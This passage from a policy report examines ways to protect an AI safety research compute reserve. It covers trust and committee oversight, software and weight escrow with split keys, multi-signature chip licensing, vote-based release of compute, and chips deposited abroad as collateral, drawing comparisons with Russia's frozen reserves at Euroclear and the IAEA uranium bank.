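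If the committee failed, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, but most of them are also the Foundation's directors. The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI had broken its undertakings. California's lawsuit of November 2026 suggests that an attorney general is willing to sue the company over safety, though that case does not concern compute. A court might take months to reach even a preliminary decision, and the state would have to show that a general duty to put safety first protected these particular chips.

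### Whether the trustees would act

Anthropic has said that it does not expect trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, so it could reply that this example asks the trust to do something it was never meant for. Trustees are concerned with rare, extreme events, such as pressure to release a model before anyone has properly checked it for catastrophic risks. The trust may be more useful there, since replacing directors is a proportionate response to a decision of that size. But a company can also deprive safety research of resources through many small decisions, none of which looks extreme.

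The company can also point to past choices. According to The Straits Times, its prospectus describes a decision not to build image and video generators so that it could direct compute to "research and safety priorities". This is some evidence that managers will give up revenue. The decision does not show how much of the compute went to safety, and the same managers could reverse it.

On the day of the flotation, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He argued that the money raised put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That may be true while cash is plentiful, but Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing infrastructure. If revenue falls short, it will badly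 need to earn money from every chip.

Nobody has seen the trust overrule Anthropic's managers in public. Fried's account suggests that trustees with real influence may get concessions in private before anyone has to vote, but a trust with no influence would look the same from outside. Mowshowitz doubts that it would oppose the managers over safety in particular, and describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees reported in 2026 include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and national security expert Richard Fontaine. They may be hard to intimidate, but they would need technical help to judge whether a research team had enough chips.

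A more limited power would suit this kind of dispute better. Anthropic could change its certificate so that managers needed the trustees' consent before letting compute for safety research fall below, say, 20 million chip-hours a quarter. An outside auditor could send the trustees the usage records every month. OpenAI could give its safety committee the same power. The trustees or committee could then refuse one request without threatening to replace the board.

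## Escrow agents and split keys

Trustees who can refuse a request still depend on managers to ask them first. An escrow agent depends on managers less, because it already has the asset or a copy of it, and written instructions on when to release it. Software companies and their customers have used escrow agreements for decades, and their experience is a useful guide to what would happen if an AI developer deposited its model weights.

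Software customers usually receive a program in a form that computers can run but people cannot easily read or change. The readable version, called source code, stays with the company that wrote it. If that company closes, its customers can keep running the program but cannot repair it. So the company gives a copy of the source code to an escrow agent, who passes it to the customers if the company stops supporting the program.

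### From deposit to release

The agreement begins by listing what the company must deposit. Source code alone is rarely enough. *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, a drafting guide from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, calls for the company to hand over whatever a competent outsider needs to run and change the program, including build instructions, maintenance notes and software from other suppliers. The company usually has a few weeks to make the deposit. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* allows 20 business days, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the standard terms of NCC, another escrow agent, allow 30 days.

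The agent then checks the deposit. A basic check confirms that the files are present and readable. In a full check, engineers try to build a working program from them. The basic check is cheaper but can miss serious gaps. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* warns that customers may receive code with poor documentation and no build instructions, or may lack the skill to use it. EscrowTech sells escrow services, so it has an interest in recommending thorough ones, but a customer who finds such a gap after the depositing company has closed can't ask that company for help.

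The release conditions specify when the customer gets the deposit. Morgan Lewis (2014), another law firm, says they are often the most contentious part of the negotiation. The agreement also limits who can rely on them. One agreement in the archive of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, lets a customer enforce the release procedure only if the customer's licence is in force, it has not defaulted and the agent's fees have been paid. A customer that does not meet all three conditions has no rights under the agreement.

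A customer who believes a condition has been met typically sends the agent a signed statement. The agent forwards it to the software company, which has a fixed time to object, perhaps ten business days. If the company does not reply, the agent releases the deposit. If it objects, the agent waits until the two sides settle or an arbitrator or court decides. The right to object protects the company against false claims, but it also lets the company delay a justified release. A short deadline for the arbitrator helps, as does a rule that the loser pays the costs.

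The customer usually pays the agent's fees. In the 10,000-chip reserve, the research partner could prepay five years of fees from its $250 million contribution. The escrow, like the trust, would then not depend on yearly payments from the developer.

Agents also limit their own liability, often to a small multiple of their fees. Suppose an agent charges $50,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees. If its carelessness lets someone steal weights that cost $500 million to train, the developer can recover at most 0.01 percent of that cost. Because suing the agent would recover so little, both sides need to choose one whose security they trust.

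### When the depositor goes bankrupt

Bankrupt companies can reject licences as well as contracts for computing capacity. In 1985 an American appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a licence to its metal-coating process, which left the customer, Lubrizol, with only a claim for damages. The decision alarmed companies that relied on licensed technology, and Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

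Under this section, a customer whose licence is rejected can either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights to the intellectual property. These rights cover any embodiment of the property, such as a copy of the code, and last for the rest of the contract (Skadden, 2010). A customer that keeps them must go on paying royalties. It also keeps its rights under supplementary agreements, which according to Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) should include an escrow agreement. It is therefore sensible for the licence and the escrow agreement to refer to each other.

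Even with this protection, the bankrupt company no longer has to provide updates or support. The customer keeps its rights only as they stood just before the bankruptcy began, so it gets nothing the company creates afterwards (FindLaw, *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*). The statute also withholds most rights to make the company perform the contract (reproduced in Cooley, *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code*, 2008).

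For the chip reserve, a research partner could therefore keep its right to use the weights but could not force the bankrupt developer to keep running the chips. To keep that right, the partner would need a licence to the weights, not just a promise of access. American law has not settled whether copyright protects weights, but the Bankruptcy Code counts trade secrets as intellectual property, and weights that a developer keeps secret may well qualify as trade secrets.

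### Why weights are harder to put in escrow

A software company that puts its source code in escrow keeps its own copy, and its customers don't mind because they only want to keep using the program. The retained copy matters more when a developer deposits model weights. Escrow can give researchers continued access to the model, but it doesn't stop the developer from running, changing or selling it.

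Access to the weights is still useful. Suppose the researchers use their 10,000 chips to study the developer's strongest model. If the developer took back the chips, it might cut off the model too. An escrow agent with a copy of the weights could send them to a named laboratory, which could rent chips elsewhere. The deposit would also need to include the software that runs the model, its settings, and a set of test questions with the expected answers, because the weights alone are a long list of numbers.

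The agent also needs to know that it has the right model. It could run the deposited model on test questions and compare the answers with those of the model the researchers use. A more exact method uses a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file is altered. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for AI training data, suggests giving the developer's compute provider the hash of the approved weights to check before it runs the model. It concedes that this fails if the developer uses its own hardware, since the developer could then run a different model from the one it submitted. Having an unrelated company operate the chips therefore helps verify the model as well as protect them.

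Releasing a dangerous model by mistake could hurt many people, whereas a mistaken release of source code mainly hurts the company that wrote it. A public release is also irreversible, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses. Legal terms offer little protection afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that people used Meta's public models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. The agent should therefore release the weights only to a laboratory with strong security, and begin by letting researchers use the model inside a closed system where they cannot copy it.

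The possible harms are also why the agreement should restore chips quickly, even at some risk of error, and be much slower to hand over weights. If arbitration takes 60 days and the researchers have no chips meanwhile, they lose 14.4 million chip-hours, worth $36 million at $2.50 an hour. Extra chips can make up that loss later, but nobody can retrieve weights that have spread across the internet.

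Deposits also go out of date. Escrow London requires a new deposit after every product release, and Morgan Lewis recommends a fixed schedule or a deadline after each update. A developer that replaces its best model every few months could comply with an annual schedule and still leave the agent with a model that nobody uses any more. The developer should therefore have to deposit each version that it releases to customers or uses widely in its own work. Internal use should count because a developer may use its most capable model for months before selling it.

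### Conditions an agent can apply

Suppose the agreement for the chip reserve obliges the agent to release the weights "if safety requires it". The researchers write that safety requires release because they have lost access to a model with worrying faults. The developer replies that safety requires keeping the weights locked up because somebody might steal them from the laboratory. Both may be sincere and partly right. The agent's business is storing files, and it has no way to decide between them, so it does nothing until a court rules.

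A condition works better when it refers to an event that the agent can confirm without judging anyone's motives.

| Weak condition | Better condition | What the change achieves |
|---|---|---|
| "If safety requires it" | A named auditor certifies that researchers received fewer than 20 million chip-hours in a calendar quarter | The agent compares two numbers |
| "If the developer obstructs the research" | The agent's own daily test finds that researchers could not log in to the model for ten days in a row | The agent doesn't need the developer's records |
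| "If the developer is in financial trouble" | The developer has stopped supplying the chips or the model for 15 days, whatever the reason | Nobody has to assess the developer's finances |
| "If the developer commits a serious breach" | A named arbitrator signs a decision that the developer has broken a listed term | The arbitrator makes the judgement and the agent checks the signature |

The financial condition refers to what the company has stopped doing and does not mention bankruptcy. This is safer because American courts often refuse to enforce a clause triggered merely by a bankruptcy filing.

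The developer could prevent a release by withholding the records the auditor needs to issue the certificate. The agreement should therefore treat a missing certificate as a shortfall if the auditor states that the developer caused the delay. The developer could also supply 20 million hours on slow or unreliable chips, so the auditor should count only hours that meet the agreed standard.

People drafting precise conditions might fail to foresee the event that matters most, such as a discovery that makes the model far more dangerous than anyone expected. One solution is to let a group of people use their judgement, so that the agent only needs to confirm that, say, three of five named people have signed. Cryptography can also make it impossible for the agent to open the deposit without the required signers.

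### Splitting a key among several holders

The developer encrypts the weights before depositing them, so the agent holds a file it cannot read. Five people then each receive a share of the key, made with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any *k* of the *n* holders can recover the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. If the key were simply cut into five pieces, losing one piece would make the file useless, and anyone with four pieces would have to guess only the last fifth of the key.

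The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. If the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, any three points on the curve are enough to find it.

Suppose the key is 42. To make any three of five shares sufficient, the computer picks two random numbers, here 15 and 8, and forms the polynomial

f(x) = 42 + 15x + 8x²

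It calculates f(x) for x = 1 to 5, divides each result by 101 and keeps only the remainder, which is called working modulo 101. For the second holder, f(2) = 42 + 30 + 32 = 104, which leaves 3.

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 65 | 3 | 58 | 28 | 14 |

For a polynomial like this one, the first three holders can find the key from the formula f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). Their shares give 195 − 9 + 58 = 244. Dividing 244 by 101 leaves a remainder of 42, which is the key. Holders 3, 4 and 5 use different multipliers and also get 244, from 10 × 58 − 15 × 28 + 6 × 14. Every other group of three has its own multipliers and gets the same key.

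Two holders cannot narrow down the key at all. Holders 1 and 2 know that the curve passes through 65 and 3, but so does 50 + 3x + 12x², which would make the key 50. For every possible key from 0 to 100, exactly one polynomial of this form fits their shares. Real keys have about 77 digits, and the prime is much larger than 101, but the arithmetic is the same.

Shamir's method protects the key only while it is split. Whoever creates the shares sees the whole key first, and whoever combines them sees it again and could keep a copy. The holders should therefore use a sealed device that creates the key, distributes the shares and later decrypts the file without showing the key to anyone. The holders have no control over copies of the file that the developer never encrypted.

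### The chance of coercion or deadlock

Suppose someone tries to force the holders to give up their shares and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding with each one, independently of the others. A single holder with the whole key would give in 10 percent of the time. With a 3-of-5 key, at least three holders have to give in:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

That is about 0.9 percent, less than a tenth of the risk with one holder.

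Holders can also die, lose their shares or become impossible to reach. If each is unavailable 10 percent of the time, again independently, the key can't be used whenever at least three are unavailable. By the same calculation, the chance of this deadlock is also about 0.9 percent. Changing the number of shares required lowers one risk and raises the other.

| Shares required | Chance that enough holders are coerced | Chance of deadlock |
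|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

For dangerous weights, it might make sense to split the key among five holders and require any four to unlock them. This raises the chance of deadlock, but a delay does less harm than a wrongful release. Passwords that restore researchers' access to their chips could require fewer holders.

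These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent of one another. If all five live under one government, it can pass a law or obtain a court order that applies to them all. If there is a 10 percent chance that it does this and everyone complies, the chance of losing the key is also 10 percent, the same as with one holder. Moving two of the five abroad changes nothing, because the government can still reach three. If it can reach only two, and the other three live under separate governments that each pose the same 10 percent risk, the chance falls to 2.8 percent. It falls to 0.9 percent only when all five live under different governments.

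Holders can have other things in common, such as an employer, a law firm or the software that stores their shares. A developer that funds the research groups of three holders may be able to get their shares without coercing anyone. Even independent holders may not be enough when the depositor is a powerful state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a state with powerful AI might steal its deposit back.

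### Chips that need several signatures

Splitting the decryption key among several holders protects model weights because nobody can run them while they are encrypted. Today's chips run for whoever controls them, so a split key protects a chip reserve only if the chips cannot run without the key holders' approval.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed a system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a small secure processor, which would check everything going in and out. If anyone opened the case, the system would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the chip. New rules would need approval from *k* of *n* authorised parties. Chips might also have to install an update about every three months to keep working.

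Unlike in Shamir's method, each party in the approval method has its own complete signing key, and the parties never combine them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out the procedure in a few lines of code. The processor ignores signatures from unknown signers and repeat signatures from the same signer, and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid ones. The parties can reuse their keys, and the signatures show who approved each update. An update can also change the list of signers, so the rules should require more signatures for that than for routine renewals. Otherwise three of five signers could replace the other two.

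*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chip licences that all or most of a group of governments would have to sign. The licences would expire, because a chip's owner can block an incoming order to stop but cannot forge a renewal. According to the paper, expiring licences are the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely.

In the running example, suppose five parties sign 90-day licences for the reserve and three signatures are enough. If the developer seizes the chips the day after a renewal, it can use them for almost 90 days, or about 21.6 million chip-hours worth $54 million. A full year's use would be worth $219 million, so a much smaller penalty would deter seizure, provided the signers refuse to renew. Weekly licences would cut the gain to about $4 million, but researchers would lose their chips whenever three signers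 were out of reach for a week.

An expired licence stops the developer from using the 10,000 chips but doesn't return them to the researchers, so they would sit idle, wasting $600,000 of compute a day. The developer could offer the researchers half the hours in return for new signatures, and the signers might reasonably decide that half is better than nothing. The signers therefore have a time inconsistency problem too, since refusing to sign is their best threat but they may be better off not carrying it out.

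Another option in the 2025 paper avoids this. The owner could irrevocably commit its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, and the chips could prove to outsiders that the commitment exists. A developer could bind its chips for five years this way without asking anyone to renew a licence. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEG cannot tell who really benefits from a computation. A chip could not apply a rule such as "safety research only", just as an escrow agent cannot apply the condition "if safety requires it". The chips could instead accept only jobs signed by an independent research committee, which would leave the judgement to people.

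The same hardware could deal with the copies a developer keeps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training. The developer could train and test the model but could not run it outside approved systems until an oversight body released the key. This would make weight escrow much stronger, because the developer would have no readable copy. But model locking has to be in place before training begins, so it would not cover models that already exist.

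All of these proposals assume that the sealed case works. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* judges that governments can probably break into the best current cases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that even a capable state could break into the cases of thousands of chips one at a time, and treats a flaw secretly added during manufacturing as the greater concern. The signing keys are also a risk, and the 2024 report left open what should happen if someone stole or deleted them. If three of the five parties to the reserve lost their keys, the chips might never run normally again.

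A permanent set of basic permissions, such as letting chips without a valid licence run in small groups, would limit the damage and prevent the signers from abusing their power. But a developer that seized the reserve could keep using the chips this way, and nobody could reliably fix a loophole in rules designed to be permanent.

### Releasing compute by vote

Three signatures show that three people agreed, but not whether the people affected by a decision support it. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, model a system in which a wider group decides how much compute an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) may use. Supporters and opponents contribute a special currency to opposite sides. The strength of each side is

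S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. The formula rewards broad support over large contributions. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each and one opponent gives 36. The opponent has contributed more, but the supporters' strength is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the opponent's is 36.

The agent may start if its supporters' strength passes a minimum and exceeds the opponents' by a set margin. A smaller margin is enough for it to continue, so minor changes in opinion don't repeatedly stop and restart it. For example, if the margins are 50 to start and 20 to continue, a lead of 64 lets the agent start. It keeps running if the lead later falls to 30, but stops if the lead falls to 15. More support releases more compute, up to a safety limit that voters cannot raise. The result becomes a signed licence listing the model, the amount of compute and the dates.

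The formula is easy to cheat if people can vote under false names. If the opponent split the same 36 units among nine invented people, the opposing strength would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)² = 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system verifies each voter's identity, but that would not stop a developer from asking its employees to vote, since they are real people.

Chandra and colleagues rate shared scientific computing as a strong fit for the system, which is encouraging for a research reserve. But their work is a mathematical model, and they exclude decisions that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, so the system would be unsuitable for deciding whether to release dangerous weights. It also depends on whoever signs the licences, because an official with sole control of the signing key can ignore the vote. They suggest dividing control of the key among representatives,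 or giving the key to a regulator or escrow agent.

### What a developer could use now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 methods in April 2026. The ratings most relevant to a chip reserve are:

| Method | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider limits who can use the chips | Deployable now | Control over chips outside the cloud |
| Provider's usage and billing records | Deployable now | A combined record across providers |
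| Inspectors visit the data centre | Deployable now | Continuous monitoring |
| Software checks roughly where chips are | Near-term | A network of trusted servers to measure distance |
| Chips stop when a licence expires | Requires research and development | Working hardware that resists its owner |
| Several parties must sign before a training run | Speculative | Any prototype, and a rule for signers who don't respond |

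Ordinary escrow and Shamir's method also work today, because they need only contracts and software. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the security features a licensed chip would use. But Nvidia designed them to protect cloud customers from one another, and they do not protect the chip from physical tampering.

Estimates of how long the new hardware would take vary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a forecast of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide use. A five-year reserve that began today would end before then, but it would need only 10,000 suitable chips, not wide use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that adding the system to existing equipment could take two to four years if that proves straightforward, after a project costing $10 million to $100 million. Otherwise, the reserve would have to wait for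 chipmakers to build the system into new models.

Until then, the developer could place the chips with an unrelated cloud operator and have the operator's software require three of five signatures before anyone changes who may use them. The agent could keep an encrypted copy of the weights, with the key split among five people in different countries, and an auditor could check the operator's records against the hours promised. The developer's engineers could then no longer reassign the chips alone, but the operator's engineers could still override the software, and the government of the country where the data centre stands could order them to.

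## Compute placed abroad as collateral

A host government's power over the chips on its soil puts a developer's reserve at risk, but a state might accept that risk on purpose. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. Americans would keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke a promise not to threaten another country's survival.

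The promise is meant to prevent a war. AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work might give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way against any rival. Patell and Guest consider it unclear whether this is possible. But a rival that feared such an advantage might attack early, while it still had a chance of winning. To hold back, the rival would have to believe that the United States would keep its promise even when hardly anyone could punish a breach.

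Seven months earlier, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposed a related idea, a neutral data centre that a third country or an international body would run and both sides of an AI agreement would inspect. The centre would mainly be used to check compliance, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) still presents it in that role. But Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that a state with compute there could not keep all its chips if it left the agreement. They suggest that rivals move chips to neutral territory gradually and in step.

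Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to the collateral proposal today, and far from obvious that it should.

### Why some costs reveal nothing

Patell and Guest adapt a standard model of how states signal their intentions. State A expects to gain a decisive advantage over State B. An aggressive A would gain V_D by exploiting that advantage, while a restrained A would gain nothing. Only A knows which type it is.

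A first chooses a signal that lowers its own payoff by m. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If B waits, A gets its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If A exploits it, B loses V_B, which is larger than c. If A holds back, both sides score zero.

B can infer different things from the signal depending on when A bears the cost. The table gives A's result in each case. V_D is zero for a restrained state.

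| Kind of cost | B attacks | A exploits its advantage | A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at once, whatever A does later | −c − m | V_D − m | −m |
| Paid later, whatever A does | −c | V_D − m | −m |
| Penalty for breaking the promise | −c | V_D − m | 0 |
| Refundable deposit | −c − m | V_D − m | 0 |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a war would cost each side $300 billion, and that exploitation would gain an aggressive A $500 billion and cost B $1,000 billion. B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is aggressive, so it expects to lose $400 billion if it waits. That is more than a war would cost, so B attacks. It would wait only if it put the chance of exploitation at 30 percent or less.

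A could try to reassure B by giving $200 billion to poor countries. A restrained A would pay this to avoid a war that would cost it $300 billion. But an aggressive A would pay it too, because it could then exploit its advantage and finish $300 billion ahead. In general, a restrained state will pay up to c (here $300 billion) to avoid the war, and an aggressive state will pay up to V_D + c (here $800 billion). An aggressive state would therefore make any gift that a restrained one would, so B learns nothing from the gift and still attacks. Spreading the payments over later years does not help, since A would owe them however it behaved.

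### What a deposit changes

A penalty for breach works differently because A can avoid it by keeping its promise. If an aggressive A would gain $500 billion by breaking its promise, a $400 billion penalty still leaves it $100 billion ahead. A $550 billion penalty would leave it $50 billion worse off, so it keeps the promise. The promise restrains an aggressive state only if the gain from breaking it, V_D, is no greater than the penalty, m. Both types then send the same signal, so B still cannot tell which one it faces, but it doesn't need to because either type would keep the promise.

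The two types can also reveal themselves, but only in the unusual case where an aggressive A fears leaving its advantage unused more than it fears a war, perhaps because B might catch up. If the penalty is also at least V_D + c, the aggressive type prefers to fight immediately and only the restrained type makes the promise.

A refundable deposit restrains an aggressive state under the same condition, V_D ≤ m. Its advantage is that the state would lose something concrete, whereas breaking a public promise damages its reputation, which a dominant state may not mind. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

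In the model, A also loses its deposit if B attacks first, as the last row of the table shows. A real depositor would probably object to this. An agreement could return the chips after an unprovoked attack, which would make the payoffs those of an ordinary penalty, but someone would have to decide whether the attack was provoked.

The model also assumes that the host will act. If there is only an 80 percent chance that A forfeits its deposit if it breaks its promise, the deposit must be at least $625 billion, rather than $500 billion, to meet the condition for keeping the promise.

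### How long the chips would stay

If the agreement returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait to attack until it has its chips back. Patell and Guest therefore favour compute over money. A state might agree to leave chips abroad indefinitely because it can keep using them, whereas money locked in an account is of little use to its owner. The agreement could instead return the deposit a set number of years after the United States reaches an agreed level of AI capability, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

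But the deposit would lose value as the chips aged. Suppose A deposits $550 billion of new chips that lose their value evenly over three years. The deposit falls below $500 billion in a little over three months, and from then on an aggressive A would do better to break its promise. To prevent this, A would have to replace about $183 billion of chips a year. A could also withdraw its deposit gradually by not sending replacements, so the agreement should count a missed shipment as a breach.

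Remote use also creates a security problem, because the host's staff would work close to the machines that run another country's AI models. Harack and colleagues know of no robust public solution to the security problems of such a site, and expect that each side might insist on a right to wipe or destroy any hardware that stores data. A cautious depositor would keep its most sensitive work at home. It would then lose less by forfeiting the chips abroad, which would make them weaker collateral than their market price suggests.

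### How large the deposit would have to be

At $30,000 per installed chip, the price assumed for the research reserve, $550 billion would pay for about 18 million chips, more than 1,800 times the number in the reserve. A smaller deposit would be easier to get through Congress but might not deter anyone.

The right amount of collateral would also change over time. If powerful AI makes the economy grow very fast, a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to the country deciding whether to forfeit it. Patell and Guest suggest letting the deposit grow with the American economy, or including things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. Compute may be better collateral than money, since a state that relies on AI for its power would lose some of that power if it forfeited the chips. But the chips abroad would have to be a large share of the state's total,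 because a state that kept nine tenths of its compute at home could probably manage without the rest.

### Whether the depositor could take it back

An aggressive state with overwhelming military power might recover its chips from the host country by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the state attacking another country. The aggressor would then have to strike the victim and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

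This assumes that the host is willing to act. Destroying the chips would not save the victim, and it would anger the most powerful state. The host might reasonably decide to do nothing, just as the keyholders of a seized reserve might renew its licences in return for half the hours. An automatic device would remove that choice. Patell and Guest, for example, describe a switch that cuts power to important military data centres when it detects a first strike, meaning an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. But an adversary could try to trigger the switch with false evidence, and the more the switch destroys, the more certain its owner will want to be that nobody can fool it.

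### When a smaller deposit is enough

These difficulties are most serious if B is sure that A will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. Real governments are likely to be less certain. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against them. They may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise only has to hold until they catch up. Patell and Guest conclude that partial reassurance could then be enough to prevent a war.

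In the example, B attacks if it puts the chance of exploitation above 30 percent. If B thinks A has only a 50 percent chance of ever gaining the advantage, the chance of exploitation is half of 40 percent, or 20 percent, so B waits even without a deposit.

Suppose instead that B is sure A will gain the advantage, but thinks an aggressive A is equally likely to value it at $200 billion or $500 billion. A deposit of $250 billion would restrain an aggressive A in the first case but not the second, so the chance of exploitation falls from 40 to 20 percent, and B waits. Half of the original deposit is enough, although it would still take more than eight million chips.

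A change of government can undo this reassurance. Patell and Guest show that when a restrained state might turn aggressive before it gains its advantage, B will wait only if the probability of that change is at most c/V_B, again 30 percent here. A full deposit is safer because it also restrains an aggressive successor, unless the new leaders want dominance even more than B had feared.

### What Europe did with Russia's reserves

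A host can also be tempted to keep chips whose owner has done nothing wrong. Harack and colleagues warn that a host state can always take a site by force, even if another country guards it. The owner's rival would be a worse custodian than a neutral country because it gains most from declaring a breach, but any country that could use the chips has some reason to look for an excuse to keep them.

Europe has faced a temptation of this kind since 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities and cash for other institutions, had much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves, and the European Union stopped it from returning them. Mediafax's *„Încă nu există o soluție miraculoasă”* reports that EU countries blocked about €210 billion of the central bank's assets. About €185 billion of this is at Euroclear, more than 80 percent of Euroclear's balance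 sheet. *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026), from the Russian state agency РИА Новости, gives a higher figure for Euroclear of €204 billion, probably because it includes other Russian assets under sanctions.

Russia had not offered this money as collateral, and no agreement specified which actions would forfeit it. The invasion is therefore weak evidence about whether an announced forfeit would deter a state. The years since the invasion are better evidence about how custodians behave.

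The EU has redirected the earnings on the assets and left the principal alone. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026), the assets had generated €3.6 billion in 2026 by the time Euroclear reported its results on 30 October. Since July 2024 Euroclear has made five payments to the EU in support of Ukraine, totalling €8 billion. The European Commission argues that these earnings do not belong to Russia. A Belgian legal source quoted in Soha's *Uỷ ban châu Âu tiết lộ số tiền thu về* (2026) compared this argument to claiming that the interest on a bank deposit does not belong to the account holder.

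The EU has also made the freeze harder to end. Until December 2025, all member states had to agree to renew it every six months, so a single government could have released the money. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a new regulation indefinitely prohibits transferring the assets, even if the ordinary sanctions lapse. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the EU exceeded its authority by using an economic power to make foreign policy.

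Attempts to use the principal have failed so far. In December 2025 EU leaders could not agree on a plan to use the assets and decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead. The Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, had strongly opposed the plan. Several foreign ministers revived the idea in a letter in August 2026, on the condition that no member state should bear undue financial risk (Blackburn, 2026, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*). On 18 November the Commission proposed to lend Ukraine another €45 billion in 2027. Officials had told The Kyiv Independent that using the Russian assets would be "at the bottom" of the list of options.

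One reason for this caution is that Euroclear still owes Russia the money. Its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned that moving the assets without also moving the matching debts would bankrupt the company. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.2 trillion roubles, about $225 billion, and in September the bank challenged the EU rule that stops it from recovering the money, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

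The other reason is reputation. The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026) describes a hearing at which a Euroclear director said that market participants had questioned Europe's commitment to protecting assets. Fakti.bg's *“Euroclear”: Russian assets affect confidence in the EU* (2026) puts the assets in Euroclear's care at about €46 trillion. The Russian reserves are 0.4 percent of that, so Euroclear could lose far more by frightening its other clients than anyone would gain by taking the reserves. A host that stored compute for many countries would have a similar reason to be careful, which a host with a single depositor would lack.

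Chips would tempt a host more than cash does, because they lose value while they sit idle. Europe has kept Russia's reserves frozen for more than four years and still has the full principal. Computing hours are the equivalent of the interest on those reserves, and a host that had already cut off the chips' owner would soon be asked why it was wasting them. The host would have less to gain from alleging a breach if forfeited chips were destroyed or their computing hours went to an international research programme.

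The parties also need to agree in advance on the terms for returning a deposit. A Commission official told the European Parliament that the reserves will stay frozen until Russia ends the war, pays compensation and no longer creates such threats. The last condition is as hard to apply as "if safety requires it" was for the escrow agent.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

An international body can own an asset that a national government guards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The Kazakh government guards it at a metal plant in the city of Oskemen. Low-enriched uranium fuels ordinary nuclear power stations, and 90 tonnes is roughly enough to fill one large reactor. The IAEA keeps this reserve so that countries that fear their suppliers will cut them off need not build their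 own enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs.

Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host agreement in August 2015, the site opened two years later, and the uranium arrived at the end of 2019. Donors, including the United States, the EU and a fund backed by the investor Warren Buffett, gave about $150 million. Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security at the site, but the IAEA owns the uranium, which, like the agency's other property, is legally immune from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation. The IAEA also made transit agreements with Russia and China, because Kazakhstan is landlocked and immunity would be of little use if the uranium could not leave. Remote users of chips held abroad would similarly depend on network cables, some of which may cross other countries.

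The IAEA's board approved the conditions for release before the bank had any uranium. A country can buy from it if:

- its supply to a power station has failed for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, and it cannot get fuel from the market or another government;
- the IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the board is not considering any safeguards problem there;
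- it has an agreement in force that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards.

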